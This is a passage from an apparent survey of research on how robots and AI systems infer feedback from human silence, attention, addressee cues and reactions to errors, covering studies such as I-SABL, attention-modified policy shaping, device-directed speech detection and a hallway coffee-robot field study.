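Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, studied this for explicit rewards and punishments. Some trainers reward correct actions and ignore mistakes, as many dog trainers do. With them, silence suggests that the action was wrong. Others punish mistakes and ignore correct actions, so silence suggests that it was right. In Loftin and colleagues' model, the trainer judges each action as right or wrong and misjudges it with probability ε. If she thinks it was right,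 she stays silent with probability μ⁺ and otherwise gives a reward. If she thinks it was wrong, she stays silent with probability μ⁻ and otherwise gives a punishment. This gives

P(silence | right action) = (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

P(silence | wrong action) = εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻.

The table below uses ε = 0.05 and assumes that the learner starts with a 50% probability that the action is right. The first three rows use values from one of Loftin and colleagues' simulations. The last row is an addition that applies the same formulas to someone who can't respond.

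| Trainer | μ⁺ | μ⁻ | Silence if right | Silence if wrong | Probability of "right" after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and punishes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Mostly rewards | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Mostly punishes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Is out of the room | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

The model also works when the robot is unsure whether the trainer is watching. If she mostly punishes, but the robot thinks there is only an even chance that she is watching, it should average the third and fourth rows. Silence then raises the probability of "right" from 0.50 to 0.62 instead of 0.86. A robot that assumed she was there would be more than 99% sure that it was doing the job correctly after three silences, even if the room were empty.

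Loftin and colleagues built two learning algorithms on the model. SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning) keeps a probability that each action is the right one in each situation and updates it with Bayes' rule after every response or silence. It has to know the trainer's habits in advance. I-SABL infers them. It looks at situations where rewards and punishments have already shown which action is right, and checks whether silence there tends to follow right actions or wrong ones. In each situation it then prefers the action with the highest score,

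α · (rewards − punishments) + β · silences,

where the counts are for that action. The weight β is positive if the trainer's silence suggests approval and negative if it suggests disapproval. Since better guesses about the right actions improve the estimate of her habits, and the reverse, I-SABL alternates between the two until its choices stop changing.

In simulations on a grid, learners that made a wrong assumption about the trainer's silence did much worse than learners that made no assumption. The table gives the average number of steps learners took to identify what the trainer wanted.

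| Learner | Trainer who does both | Trainer who mostly rewards | Trainer who mostly punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infers the trainer's habits (I-SABL) | 44 | 69 | 76 |
| Ignores silence | 47 | 153 | 191 |
| Takes silence as "wrong" | 67 | 65 | Usually failed |
| Takes silence as "right" | 66 | Usually failed | 51 |

Loftin and colleagues tested I-SABL with real people in an online game where trainers taught a cartoon dog to chase away rats. I-SABL learned the task perfectly in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for a version of SABL that ignored silence. Only 26 people completed a session in that comparison, and many of them had experience with dogs, which favours a method that can interpret silence. Across the two volunteer studies, trainers mostly rewarded in 125 of 227 sessions, used both reward and punishment in 93, and mostly punished in 6. Paid online workers who trained the same dog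 used both in 85% of sessions.

These figures suggest that a robot shouldn't treat every silence as weak approval. When volunteers deliberately trained the dog, their silence indicated a mistake far more often than a success. But people who live with a robot may behave differently from people in a training session. Few people praise a dishwasher for finishing its cycle, though they complain when it leaves the plates dirty, and they may come to treat a familiar robot the same way. The robot has to learn its owner's habit, which may change. One of Loftin and colleagues' trainers at first rewarded every correct response and ignored mistakes, then began to reward correct responses only at random. Her silence was a sign of error early on but much weaker evidence of one later, and the model doesn't represent this change.

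An experiment with the video game Pac-Man seems to favour the optimistic reading of silence, that it means "good". In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) had 26 people judge recorded moves as correct or bad, and the people stayed silent about 30% of the time. A learner did better when it counted silence as "good" rather than "bad", even with people whom the researchers had told that silence would mean the move could have been better. However, most of the recorded moves were sensible, and labelling every move "good" also worked better than labelling every move "bad". The result may therefore reflect the quality of the moves more than what people meant by their silence.

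### Trying new things only under supervision

A robot can also use a person's attention to decide when to experiment. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2018), in *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration*, give the example of a robot that can already put cups away but is still looking for a faster way. If it experiments while nobody is there to stop it, its owner may come home to broken glass. Their method, attention-modified policy shaping (AMPS), has the robot experiment when someone is watching and use approved actions when nobody is.

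AMPS builds on policy shaping, a method that treats feedback as a judgement on an action instead of a reward to collect. Let δ be the number of positive responses to an action in a given situation minus the number of negative ones, and let C be the probability that any one response is correct. The probability that the action is good is then

P_c(a) = C^δ / [C^δ + (1 − C)^δ].

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues set C to 0.9. An action with no feedback has δ = 0 and a probability of 0.5. One positive response raises this to 0.9 and two raise it to 0.99, while one negative response lowers it to 0.1. Silence leaves δ unchanged, so the method, unlike I-SABL, doesn't treat silence as evidence of the teacher's opinion.

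The robot also learns from rewards in its environment, which give it a separate probability P_q(a) of choosing each action. It multiplies the two and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P(a) = P_q(a) · P_c(a) / Σ P_q(a′) · P_c(a′).

Suppose a robot can push a cup in three ways, and the environment gives it no reason to prefer any of them. The robot's owner has approved the first, criticized the second and never commented on the third. The robot chooses the first with probability 0.60, the second with 0.07 and the third with 0.33. Ordinary policy shaping uses these probabilities whether or not the owner is in the room, so the robot would try the third push 33% of the time even when alone.

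AMPS restricts which actions the robot can choose from, depending on whether someone is watching. If someone is, the robot flips a virtual coin to choose between the actions that the person hasn't yet seen in this situation and those with more positive than negative feedback. If nobody is watching, it considers only the second group. It picks an action within the group using the formula above, or uses ordinary policy shaping if the group is empty.

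That last provision weakens the safety argument. When a robot is alone in a situation nobody has commented on, it has no approved action to use, so it explores as before. An action also counts as approved after a single positive response, and that response could be a mistake. The method makes accidents less likely in familiar situations, but a robot that must never break a glass would also need a way to stop and wait.

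In simulation, a robot had to push a cup to a spot on the edge of a table without pushing it off. A simulated teacher responded to 90% of actions while attentive and to none while inattentive. The researchers added up the rewards over 100 rounds to get the area under the learning curve.

| Share of rounds with attention | Advantage of AMPS over ordinary policy shaping |
|---|---|
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 26% |
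| 100% | 6% |

The advantage is largest when attention is scarce, as the argument for the method predicts.

The test with people was much less conclusive. Fourteen people taught a real robot arm to push the cup, and the researchers analysed data from 10 of them, each of whom used only one of the two methods. The participants gave feedback for ten rounds, sat behind a curtain for five, returned for four and left the robot alone for one. AMPS earned slightly more over these 20 rounds, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.79). The researchers then continued each robot's learning in simulation for another 130 rounds, and AMPS was again ahead, but not significantly (p = 0.085). The experimenters also set the periods of attention in advance, so the robot never had to detect whether anyone was watching.

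Infants do roughly the opposite of AMPS. Repacholi and colleagues let 18-month-olds see an adult get angry at someone for playing with an object in a particular way, then gave them the object. The infants tended not to copy the action while the adult watched them, but tended to copy it despite her earlier anger if she read a magazine or closed her eyes. They apparently expected her to get angry only if she could see them. The AMPS policy is better for a robot whose experiments can break things.

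If a robot experiments only in front of its owner, she will see an unusually clumsy sample of its behaviour, which is a drawback when the robot learns from her reactions. People judge an action partly against what they have come to expect, so her praise and complaints will reflect the behaviour she sees rather than the robot's more reliable work while she is out.

### Sensing attention and asking for it

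In the follow-up *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping*, Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues (2019) had the robot detect the teacher's attention on its own and ask for it when needed. The robot called the teacher over if no action in its current situation had more positive than negative feedback and enough actions had passed since its last request. It then experimented while she watched. Between requests, it worked alone, using approved actions where it had any.

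Twelve people each taught a robot to sort coloured cups while copying lists of words at another table. They did this once under each of three arrangements, and the robot took 12 actions each time.

| Who decided when the person should watch | Actions that got feedback | Words copied |
|---|---|---|
| The person | 5.8 | 77 |
| The robot, at fixed intervals | 4.0 | 120 |
| The robot, when unsure | 3.0 | 136 |

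When the robot called people over only if it was unsure, they copied 77% more words than when they decided for themselves when to go over. They copied 13% more than when the robot called them at fixed intervals, so part of the 77% gain came from having the robot manage their time at all. The robots learned about equally well in all three cases, though 12 actions may be too few to reveal a difference. People didn't find any arrangement significantly more annoying than the others.

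To detect attention, the researchers asked participants to wear a red jacket, and an overhead camera checked for red in an area in front of the robot's table before each action. This was a sensible shortcut for the experiment, but it measures presence rather than gaze. The robot would have counted someone reading her phone at the table as attentive. It counted participants at the other table as absent, even though they could glance over and hear the cups being set down. If one of them had groaned at a misplaced cup, the robot could not have taken the groan into account.

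## Address: whether words and gestures are directed at the machine

Suppose a cook says "not there" while a robot is holding a cup over a shelf and her sister is putting a bowl on the table. The robot should stop if the cook is talking to it and carry on if she is talking to her sister. *Addressee detection* is the task of deciding, from an utterance and its setting, whether someone is speaking to the machine, to another person or to the whole group. In terms of the four-way scheme described earlier, this task covers whether a remark is addressed to the robot but not whether it is about the robot. Gestures can be ambiguous in the same way, since a wave may be meant for the robot or for a neighbour standing behind it, but most research concerns speech.

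Several cues can help show whether a person is addressing the machine. The wording may include a name, or a request that only one listener could carry out. Speakers often look at the person they are addressing. A reply usually goes to whoever spoke last, and if the machine has just asked a question, the next remark is probably an answer to it. Kim, Anjum and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Attention System (SAS)*, cite evidence that people speak to devices more loudly, slowly and deliberately than to each other, and at a higher pitch. These cues will weaken if people come to talk to machines as they talk to their friends.

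The cues often conflict. For *Whom to Respond To?*, Zhu, Miyoshi and Okafuji (2025) recorded pairs of people near a small humanoid robot in a mock shopping mall. In one recording, a visitor looks at the robot and says to a companion, "There's a guide robot." The companion also looks at the robot and says, "Wow, that's amazing."

| Cue for the companion's remark | Likely addressee |
|---|---|
| The companion is looking at the robot | The robot |
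| The visitor spoke last | The visitor |
| The wording comments on what the visitor pointed out | The visitor |
| The robot hasn't said anything yet | The visitor |

The annotators decided that the companion was talking to the visitor, so a robot that relied on gaze alone would have been wrong. They still decided that the robot should respond, and in the recording it greets both people and asks whether they are looking for something. So knowing whom a remark is for isn't enough to decide whether to reply.

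### Voice assistants without a wake word

Voice assistants have mostly avoided this problem by requiring a wake word, such as "Alexa", before a request. Repeating the word breaks up a conversation, so companies have developed *device-directed speech detection*, which estimates whether someone is talking to the device even when they don't use the wake word.

A detector of this kind gives each utterance a score *s* and accepts the utterance if the score reaches a threshold *t*. It can make two kinds of error:

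false acceptance rate = P(s ≥ t | the utterance is not for the device)

false rejection rate = P(s < t | the utterance is for the device).

Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. The *equal error rate* is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are the same. Researchers can use this single number to compare detectors, although a product may use a different threshold if one error is worse than the other.

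*A Multimodal Approach to Device-Directed Speech Detection with Large Language Models* (Wagner, Churchill and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector developed at Apple. It gives the language model GPT-2 the speech recognizer's best guess at the words, a numerical summary of the sound, and four measures of how the recognizer reached its guess, such as its confidence and the number of alternative words it considered. GPT-2 then estimates the probability that the speech is meant for the device. The researchers tried two existing networks for summarizing the sound: Whisper, built for speech recognition, and CLAP, built to match sounds of all kinds with written descriptions.

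| Information used | Equal error rate with Whisper | With CLAP |
|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 10.98% | 19.13% |
| Words only | 12.15% | 12.15% |
| Sound, words and recognizer measures | 7.95% | 7.45% |

With CLAP, the combination cut the equal error rate by 39% compared with words alone and by 61% compared with sound alone. The second reduction was so large partly because CLAP did poorly by itself. With Whisper, the combination cut the rate by 28% compared with sound alone. A larger version of GPT-2 later lowered the rate to 6.53%.

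When requests are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct detections, as they can with looks at a robot. If one remark in 20 is meant for the device, about 60% of the remarks that a detector accepts at an equal error rate of 7.45% will be meant for someone else.

Newer systems make more use of earlier requests. After "play music", the request "turn it up a bit" is probably for the assistant, but on its own it could be for someone near the heating controls. Rudovic, Dighe and colleagues (2024), in *Device-Directed Speech Detection for Follow-up Conversations Using Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on pairs of requests like these. With false rejections held at 10%, adding the earlier request reduced false acceptances from 8.3% to 4.8%. But when they only described the task to a language model in a prompt, without training, adding the earlier request raised false acceptances from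 47% to 75%.

In *Adaptive Knowledge Distillation for Device-Directed Speech Detection*, Chi, Pesce and colleagues (2025) used a large speech model to help train a detector small enough to run efficiently on a device. This improved the detector's equal error rate by 26% for requests with a keyword and 19% for follow-ups without one.

Kim and colleagues' system decides whether speech is meant for the device before the speech is transcribed. They point out that "do it again" can sound the same whoever it is for, so their system keeps a short history of the interaction. On 60 hours of in-house test recordings, it reached an F1 of 0.86 from sound alone and 0.95 with a camera added. Without the history, the version with the camera fell to 0.57. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that history probably matters less in everyday speech, because they deliberately included many ambiguous phrases.

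### Language models in group conversations

A language model can also use the meaning of a conversation to work out whom a remark is for, but early results were poor. In *An LLM Benchmark for Addressee Recognition in Multi-modal Multi-party Dialogue*, Inoue, Lala and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o transcripts of three people chatting in Japanese and asked whom, if anyone, the last speaker was inviting to speak next. GPT-4o was right 80.9% of the time, but always answering "nobody" would have been right 80.6% of the time, because speakers singled nobody out in 312 of the 387 turns.

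GPT-4o did almost exactly that. Of the 75 turns in which the speaker did single someone out, it recognized only 15 and named the right person in 9. Accuracy fell to 75.2% when the researchers added the speaker's gaze, which software had estimated from video. GPT-4o still recognized only 15 of the 75 turns, though it now named the right person in 12. But it also found an addressee in 33 of the turns that had none, up from 8. Speakers have to look somewhere even when they aren't addressing anyone in particular, so a model that treats every look as a sign of address will find too many addressees.

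*Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (Fukuda, Kano and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people, using recordings of four-person meetings in English. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the addressee of 61% of utterances and people identified 67%, while always answering "the group" would have been right for 28%. The people were not native speakers of English, so the gap between the model and native speakers may be larger. Gemini's score fell to 38% without the earlier conversation, but only to 60% without the sound and video. Adding written labels showing where the speaker was looking raised the score to 64%, which suggests that the model was getting little information about gaze from the video.

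Information about relationships can also help identify who is being addressed. Jin, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Role, Take Your Turn*, tested GPT-5 mini on scripts of Chinese television dramas. It identified exactly the right addressees for 73% of lines when given only the characters' names, and for 79% when also given their relationships. In a smaller set of English scripts, the relationship information made no significant difference to GPT-5 mini, though it helped the other three models tested.

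Models still have trouble recognizing that a request is meant for the machine when nobody says its name. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Duplex-MPE*, wrote 2,000 pairs of conversations among several people and an assistant called Aria. In one conversation in each pair, someone addresses Aria by name when making a request. In the other, only the context shows that the request is for Aria. Gemini 3.1 Pro, working from transcripts, chose to respond to 94.7% of the requests that named Aria and 30.4% of those that didn't.

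Ma and colleagues also tested eight systems that listen and speak at the same time. These responded about equally often to both versions, either because they used the context or because they ignored the name. PersonaPlex can't have been very selective, since it spoke during 96% of the periods when it should have stayed silent. The best, MiniCPM-o 4.5, responded to about 95% of requests meant for Aria and spoke after only 4% of those meant for other people or devices, though fewer than half of its answers were correct.

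### LookAway: when the speaker faces the wrong listener

Speakers usually face the person they are addressing, so ordinary recordings can't show whether a model weighs that cue against others or simply follows it. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki, October 2026) introduced LookAway, a set of artificial conversations designed to show the difference. Each of its 40 sessions puts two characters and an AI agent in a virtual room for 30 turns. A program first chose the addressee of each turn, and a language model then wrote the words.

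Of the 1,200 turns, 240 are clearly for the agent and 640 are clearly for the other character. The remaining 320 are ambiguous. For example, a character called Tom asks, "What are the most critical success factors for this project?", which could be for either listener. Half of the ambiguous turns are for the agent. In 200 of the 320, the speaker faces the true addressee, and in the other 120 the speaker faces the other listener. The models were told where the speaker was looking in a line of text, such as "Tom 4.6m, looking at you", so mistakes in estimating gaze from video couldn't affect the results.

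The researchers tested Qwen3.6, Mistral Small 3.2 and Nemotron 3, three open-weight models small enough to run on a single graphics card. On every turn, the model had to respond or stay silent. Qwen and Mistral were right on about 99% of the clear turns. Nemotron responded to 62% of the turns that were clearly for the other character, so the researchers left it out of the main comparison.

| Ambiguous turns | Model | Correct without direction | Correct with direction |
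|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker faces the addressee | Qwen | 56.0% | 99.5% |
| | Mistral | 70.0% | 96.5% |
| Speaker faces the other listener | Qwen | 55.0% | 9.2% |
| | Mistral | 62.5% | 11.7% |

In these runs the models also had a profile of the speaker. Adding the other character's profile changed little, and with or without it the models went by the direction the speaker was facing in 85% to 94% of the conflicting turns. When Tom asked the agent his question while facing the other character, Qwen often responded if it wasn't given the direction he was facing and stayed silent if it was.

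Warnings had little effect. The researchers mildly warned Qwen that direction was sometimes misleading, and in a stronger warning they also told it to rely on the conversation when the cues conflicted. Its accuracy on conflicting turns rose from 9.2% to 15.0% with the mild warning and 18.3% with the strong one. But when the speaker faced the addressee, its accuracy fell from 99.5% to 96.0% and 91.5%, respectively. Over all 320 ambiguous turns, accuracy stayed at 66% with the mild warning and fell to 64% with the strong one.

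The 9% score is less bad than it looks, because the words were deliberately ambiguous and following the speaker's direction was a sensible guess. Four people who read some of the ambiguous turns without knowing which way the speaker faced did no better than chance. Following the speaker's direction raised Qwen's accuracy over all the ambiguous turns from 56% to 66%. People might well make the same mistakes, but the researchers didn't ask them to judge the conflicting turns. The study also can't show whether a model would let a speaker's direction override clear words, because the speaker always faced the addressee in the clear turns.

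The recordings from the imitation mall are a closer test of that, because people there chose their own words. GPT-4o correctly decided whether and to whom the robot should respond 67.0% of the time when speakers looked at the person they were addressing, but only 22.4% of the time when they didn't. A much smaller model that Zhu and colleagues trained on such recordings scored 72.2% and 60.0% in the same two conditions. GPT-4o is an old model, but the comparison suggests that the recordings contained usable evidence that it missed.

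A household robot that relies too heavily on which way a person is facing could also learn something false. If it has just added a pinch of salt to one pan, and a cook faces it while telling her sister "that's too much salt" about another, it may take the remark as criticism of its own cooking.

### Address as a matter of degree

These tests treat a remark as either meant for a given listener or not. In *On the Structure of Address in Multi-Party Dialogue* (July 2026), Mori, Inoue and colleagues proposed treating address as a matter of degree. Three annotators labelled the addressees of 3,078 turns in three-person Japanese conversations and agreed only moderately (Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, on the same scale as Cohen's kappa). Researchers usually settle such disagreements by majority vote, but Mori and colleagues argue that some of them reflect real ambiguity in how people address each other.

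In one conversation, A, B and C are discussing a club trip to Tokyo. C asks B what they were supposed to do there. B doesn't know, and asks A whether there was anything. A looks at C and says, "Shopping." This mainly answers C, but it also answers B. Two annotators labelled it as addressed to C, and the third chose "everyone".

To represent such cases, Mori and colleagues give each listener an *address level* between 0 and 1. For two listeners, the levels form a point θ = (θ₁, θ₂). A remark purely for listener 1 is at (1, 0), one purely for listener 2 is at (0, 1), and one for nobody is at (0, 0). A remark for everyone is at (1, 1) rather than (0.5, 0.5), because speaking to two people doesn't mean speaking less to each of them. The levels are estimated from the annotators' labels, on the assumption that annotator *j* chooses label *c* with probability

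P(c) ∝ exp(αⱼ꜀ − λ꜀ · ‖θ − v꜀‖²).

Here v꜀ is the label's point, αⱼ꜀ is the annotator's general tendency to use the label, and λ꜀ sets how quickly the label's probability falls with distance. Two votes for C and one for "everyone" therefore suggest a high level for C and a lower one for B.

These levels were better than yes-or-no labels at predicting who would speak next, how much of the time each listener would look at the speaker and, by a small margin, how often listeners would say things like "uh-huh". This doesn't prove that address comes in degrees. A middling level could mean that a remark was partly for someone, or that the annotators couldn't tell whether it was entirely for them or not at all. A majority vote discards the annotators' doubts, so any measure that kept them might have predicted behaviour better.

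Address levels would still be useful to a robot that learns. Suppose it breaks a plate and the cook glances at it while saying to her sister, "Well, that's one less to wash." A yes-or-no detector must classify the remark as either a message to the robot or a private joke. A robot that estimated its address level at 0.3 could fetch a brush without joining in the conversation.

The robot should consider how much of the remark is meant for it when interpreting the words, since people may phrase a complaint differently for a robot than for a sister. But it shouldn't reduce how much it learns from the remark to 30%, because the joke is about the broken plate even if little of it is meant for the robot.

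### Commands that grade nothing and complaints to a friend

As the four-way scheme implies, address is neither necessary nor sufficient for feedback. "Turn on the oven" is addressed to the robot but contains no judgment of its work, while a cook who tells a friend on the phone that she will never let the robot near her mother's china again is judging its work without speaking to it. Some commands are also corrections, like the repeated request for a lemon. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) makes a similar distinction when it labels messages to chatbots, separating requests to continue an answer from requests to redo an unsatisfactory one.

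In the invented example below, a robot overhears 100 remarks in an evening.

| | Judges the robot's work | Doesn't judge it |
|---|---|---|
| **Addressed to the robot** | 6 | 34 |
| **Not addressed to the robot** | 9 | 51 |

If the robot uses address to decide what counts as feedback, it will mistake 34 commands and questions for judgements of its work and miss 9 of the 15 real judgements.

Device-directed speech detectors create this problem when a robot uses them to decide what to learn from, because they are designed to discard speech that isn't meant for the device. A system such as Kim and colleagues' discards it before transcription, so the robot would never receive the complaint about the china. Discarding speech this early saves computation and protects the privacy of the phone call, and many owners may prefer it.

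Ma and colleagues count it as a mistake for an assistant to speak up when people merely mention it. That is a good rule for conversation, but some of those mentions could be the most candid feedback the assistant gets.

### Chat assistants: which messages judge the last answer

People who type to a chat assistant address nearly every message to it, so the remaining question is which messages evaluate its last answer. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 82% expressed no clear judgement, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. In a manual check of 200 messages, about 86% of the neutral ones were new requests unrelated to the previous answer, and the rest were follow-up questions about it.

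Chat users' complaints outnumbered their praise by about 17 to 1, whereas the people who trained Sophie and those who played Space Invaders beside the Nao robot gave mostly positive feedback. Researchers had asked those people for feedback, but chat users mostly volunteer it when something has gone wrong and move on when they are satisfied.

How much feedback researchers find also depends on what they count. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 34 WildChat conversations closely and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages. Their sample is small, but the difference probably comes mainly from their counting rephrased requests and requests for missing details as negative feedback. One of their examples is "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" Peng and colleagues, by contrast, treat relevant follow-up questions as a sign of positive engagement when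 they build their training data, so they could count a message as positive that Liu, Zhang and Choi would count as negative.

*MonitrLLM* (2026) offers some support for the negative reading. Participants reported a failure in 30.0% of conversations with follow-up messages, compared with 12.0% of those with a single exchange. But most conversations with follow-ups had no reported failure, so a follow-up is weak evidence of dissatisfaction.

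Even a clear judgement can be a poor guide to an answer's quality. Liu and colleagues found users praising chatbots for going along with harmful requests, and Peng and colleagues found users complaining when a chatbot had rightly refused one. Before training a model to score answers, Peng and colleagues corrected 572 such complaints among its roughly 186,000 training examples. The corrections raised the share of test cases in which the model scored a justified refusal above a harmful answer from 28.5% to 90.4%. On harmless requests, however, they lowered the share in which it scored a helpful answer above a needless refusal from 97.0% to 72.0%.

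## Outside the laboratory: groups, phones and changing expectations

People usually type to a chat assistant alone, but people near a robot in a public place may also be reacting to friends, their phones or strangers walking past. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, recorded such reactions by leaving a coffee-making robot in a university building for about three weeks.

### A coffee robot in a hallway

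The robot was an arm beside a capsule coffee machine, in a hallway with seats nearby. It ran for six hours a day with no experimenter present. Customers ordered up to five drinks on a touchscreen and paid on the honor system. The arm then turned on the machine, inserted a capsule, put a cup underneath, pressed the button and delivered the drink. It had no barrier, but if someone reached into its workspace, it paused and gave a warning through a loudspeaker, which was the only time it spoke. Tape on the floor marked the area the cameras recorded, and customers gave their consent on the touchscreen.

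The researchers programmed four errors, which occurred at random and at most once per drink. The robot could leave out the capsule, leave out the cup, fail to press the button, or fail to pick up the cup once the coffee was ready. It then corrected the error so that customers got their drink. It also made unplanned errors, such as dropping a capsule, and didn't correct those.

Forty-nine people took part in 39 complete interactions, 26 with one person and 13 with groups of two to seven. Fourteen of the 39 interactions were return visits. People experienced 43 errors in 25 of the interactions.

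Two coders reviewed the recordings and, for each error, marked when someone could first have noticed it and when someone visibly reacted. They noted what people did and what seemed to have prompted it. They also scored each sentence by how much it revealed. For example, "Oh, no no no" shows only that something is wrong, while "Hey, again, it missed the coffee" also describes the problem.

### How people reacted to errors

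People reacted to 42 of the 43 errors (97.67%). This figure doesn't measure how many errors a robot could detect, because the coders already knew where the errors were and could look for a reaction however late it came.

Reactions came after an average delay of 18.81 seconds, with a standard deviation of 36.56 seconds. This wide spread suggests that many came fairly quickly and a few took a minute or more. One customer said "hmm hot water" on receiving the drink. A robot that looked only at the few seconds around each action, as the taxi experiment did, would have linked such a remark to delivering the cup instead of to whatever had gone wrong earlier.

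People often reacted again as the consequences of an uncorrected error appeared. In one interaction, the arm dropped a capsule on the floor, went through the motions of inserting it, and brewed a cup of hot water. The customer first responded "Oh no" and later explained that the machine couldn't brew without a capsule. Of the 22 errors the robot failed to correct promptly, 14 drew further reactions, and in 9 of those 14 the later reactions were more explicit. A robot could therefore get clearer evidence by waiting, but the coffee might be spoiled by then.

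People talked to members of their group during 51% of the errors and to the robot during 14%. (The published total for all talk is 49%, so at least one of these figures must be slightly wrong.) The 51% is a share of all 43 errors, including those that happened when the customer was alone, so it understates how much groups talked. Other percentages in the paper imply that groups saw only 23 of the errors, so group members must have talked to each other during nearly all of those.

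When groups saw an error, someone in the group also described or explained the problem in 22 of 23 cases, compared with 3 of 20 for people who were alone. Most of these remarks were probably about the robot but not addressed to it, so a filter for device-directed speech would have discarded this information.

### Which expressions distinguish errors

The table below shows how often the coders saw various kinds of behaviour.

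| Behaviour | Share of the 43 errors | Share of the 39 interactions, outside errors |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
| Laughing | 35% | 33% |
| Physically helping the robot | 44% | 0% |
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |
| Freezing | 14% | 0% |
| Looking away | 23% | 56% |

The two columns have different denominators, so dividing one by the other does not give a likelihood ratio. The first is per error, and people's initial reactions to an error lasted 9.48 seconds on average. The second is per interaction, and interactions lasted over five minutes on average, so people had much longer in which to smile. The ratio of about 1 for smiles therefore does not rule them out as evidence of an error.

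A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If people smiled at random moments, and 62% of five-minute periods contained a smile, the chance of a smile in any ten seconds would be

1 − (1 − 0.62)^(10/300) ≈ 0.03.

Smiles accompanied 60% of errors, so they probably clustered around errors, but the likelihood ratio is below 20. People tend to smile in bursts, and the coders examined periods in which someone was already reacting. A robot also has to distinguish errors from other events that make people smile, such as a friend's joke, rather than from random moments.

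Grimaces distinguish errors better. Nobody grimaced except during an error, although the error-free periods were far longer. But 39 interactions are too few to show that grimaces outside errors are extremely rare, and a robot that waited for a grimace would miss about four errors in five. Helping the robot is also a strong sign of an error, partly because people have little reason to help when nothing is wrong.

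In *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes in a Learning from Demonstration Task* (Hayes, Moosaei and Riek, 2016), eleven people taught a small humanoid robot to dance the Hokey Pokey, one limb at a time. The robot repeated what it had learned, sometimes with a deliberate mistake, and asked whether it had been right. Coders counted each kind of human response per demonstration, whether the robot had performed correctly or not.

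| Behaviour | Average per correct demonstration | Per incorrect demonstration | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head shake | 0.01 | 0.21 | 21 |
| Lowered eyebrows | 0.06 | 0.26 | 4.3 |
| Frown | 0.21 | 0.53 | 2.5 |
| Smile | 0.07 | 0.15 | 2.1 |
| Nod | 0.07 | 0.13 | 1.9 |
| Glance away | 0.24 | 0.42 | 1.8 |

These are average counts from very few people, and one kind of mistake added moves, which gave people more time to react. Still, they suggest that a frown is weaker evidence of a mistake than a shake of the head. Hayes and colleagues write that nods and smiles seemed common when the robot was right, but in their averages both were about twice as frequent when it was wrong. Some people apparently found the first mistake funny and frowned only when the robot made another.

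### Friends, phones and first visits

The coffee robot's recordings were more informative but harder to interpret when people visited with friends. Groups produced 2.81 sentences a minute that evaluated the robot, speculated about it or recalled earlier visits, about 14 times the rate of 0.20 for people on their own. They also produced 4.18 irrelevant sentences a minute, about 40 times the rate of 0.10 for people on their own. Group members could also react to one another, so a single cause could produce several smiles, some of them in response to the first smile.

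Phones were another distraction. People used them in 38% of interactions outside errors, and Stiber and colleagues note that phones often blocked people's faces. But in 44% of interactions, people filmed the robot with their phones. A system that treated every look at a phone as a distraction would discard the reactions of customers watching the robot on their screens.

Filming, clapping and thumbs-up gestures also suggest that many people were responding to the robot's novelty. A first-time visitor may smile because a robot is making coffee at all, so the smile is weak evidence of how well it inserted the capsule. Five of the seven people who came back stopped filming, and three paid less attention, for instance looking at their phones or walking away while the robot worked. This made their reactions harder to observe, whether or not the reactions also faded as they did in the Space Invaders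 games.

Repeated errors had a similar effect within a single visit. In 6 of the 13 interactions with more than one error, people disengaged, and in 9 they stepped in to help. In the dance study, two people picked up something else to look at while the robot performed, and one looked away throughout a correct performance. A robot that corrects its earlier mistakes could therefore get no approval for doing so, because the person may have stopped watching.

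### Reactions when the robot did nothing wrong

Some customers mistook the coffee robot's correct actions for errors. It gripped cups tightly to avoid dropping them, pulled hard on the capsule dispenser, and used two cups so that a full one wouldn't be too hot to hold. When a customer reacted to the second cup as a mistake, the robot would be right to attribute the reaction to its own action. But if it learned to use one cup, the next customer might burn their fingers. It would do better to explain the second cup, and change only if people still objected once they knew the reason.

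Other errors began with the customers. People physically helped the robot during 44% of the errors, but it couldn't recognize their help, and they sometimes made mistakes. When a mistake caused another failure, they didn't realize they were responsible and blamed the robot. Suppose a customer puts a capsule in crookedly, the machine dispenses hot water, and she groans at what she takes to be the robot's failure. The robot has no reason to change how it inserts capsules, but to recognize this, it would need a record of her actions as well as its own.

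People can make the opposite mistake by blaming themselves for a robot's failures. Four of the 11 dance teachers partly did this, for instance because they thought they had skipped a move. One of these teachers might grimace out of annoyance at their own teaching, even though the researchers had programmed the robot to get the dance wrong.

Three of the seven returning visitors also reacted when an error they expected didn't happen. One said "oh it worked this time", and another leaned in, smiled and gave a thumbs-up. Customers reacted this way within a single visit too, when the robot failed on the first drink and then got past the same point on the second. Smiling and leaning in were also among the most common reactions to errors, so an error detector could easily mistake these responses to success for signs of failure. As with the virtual dogs, the response depends on what people have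 come to expect. A robot would therefore need to keep a record of which errors each customer had seen, since a newcomer has no reason to be relieved when it picks up a capsule.

### Whether noise depends on the question

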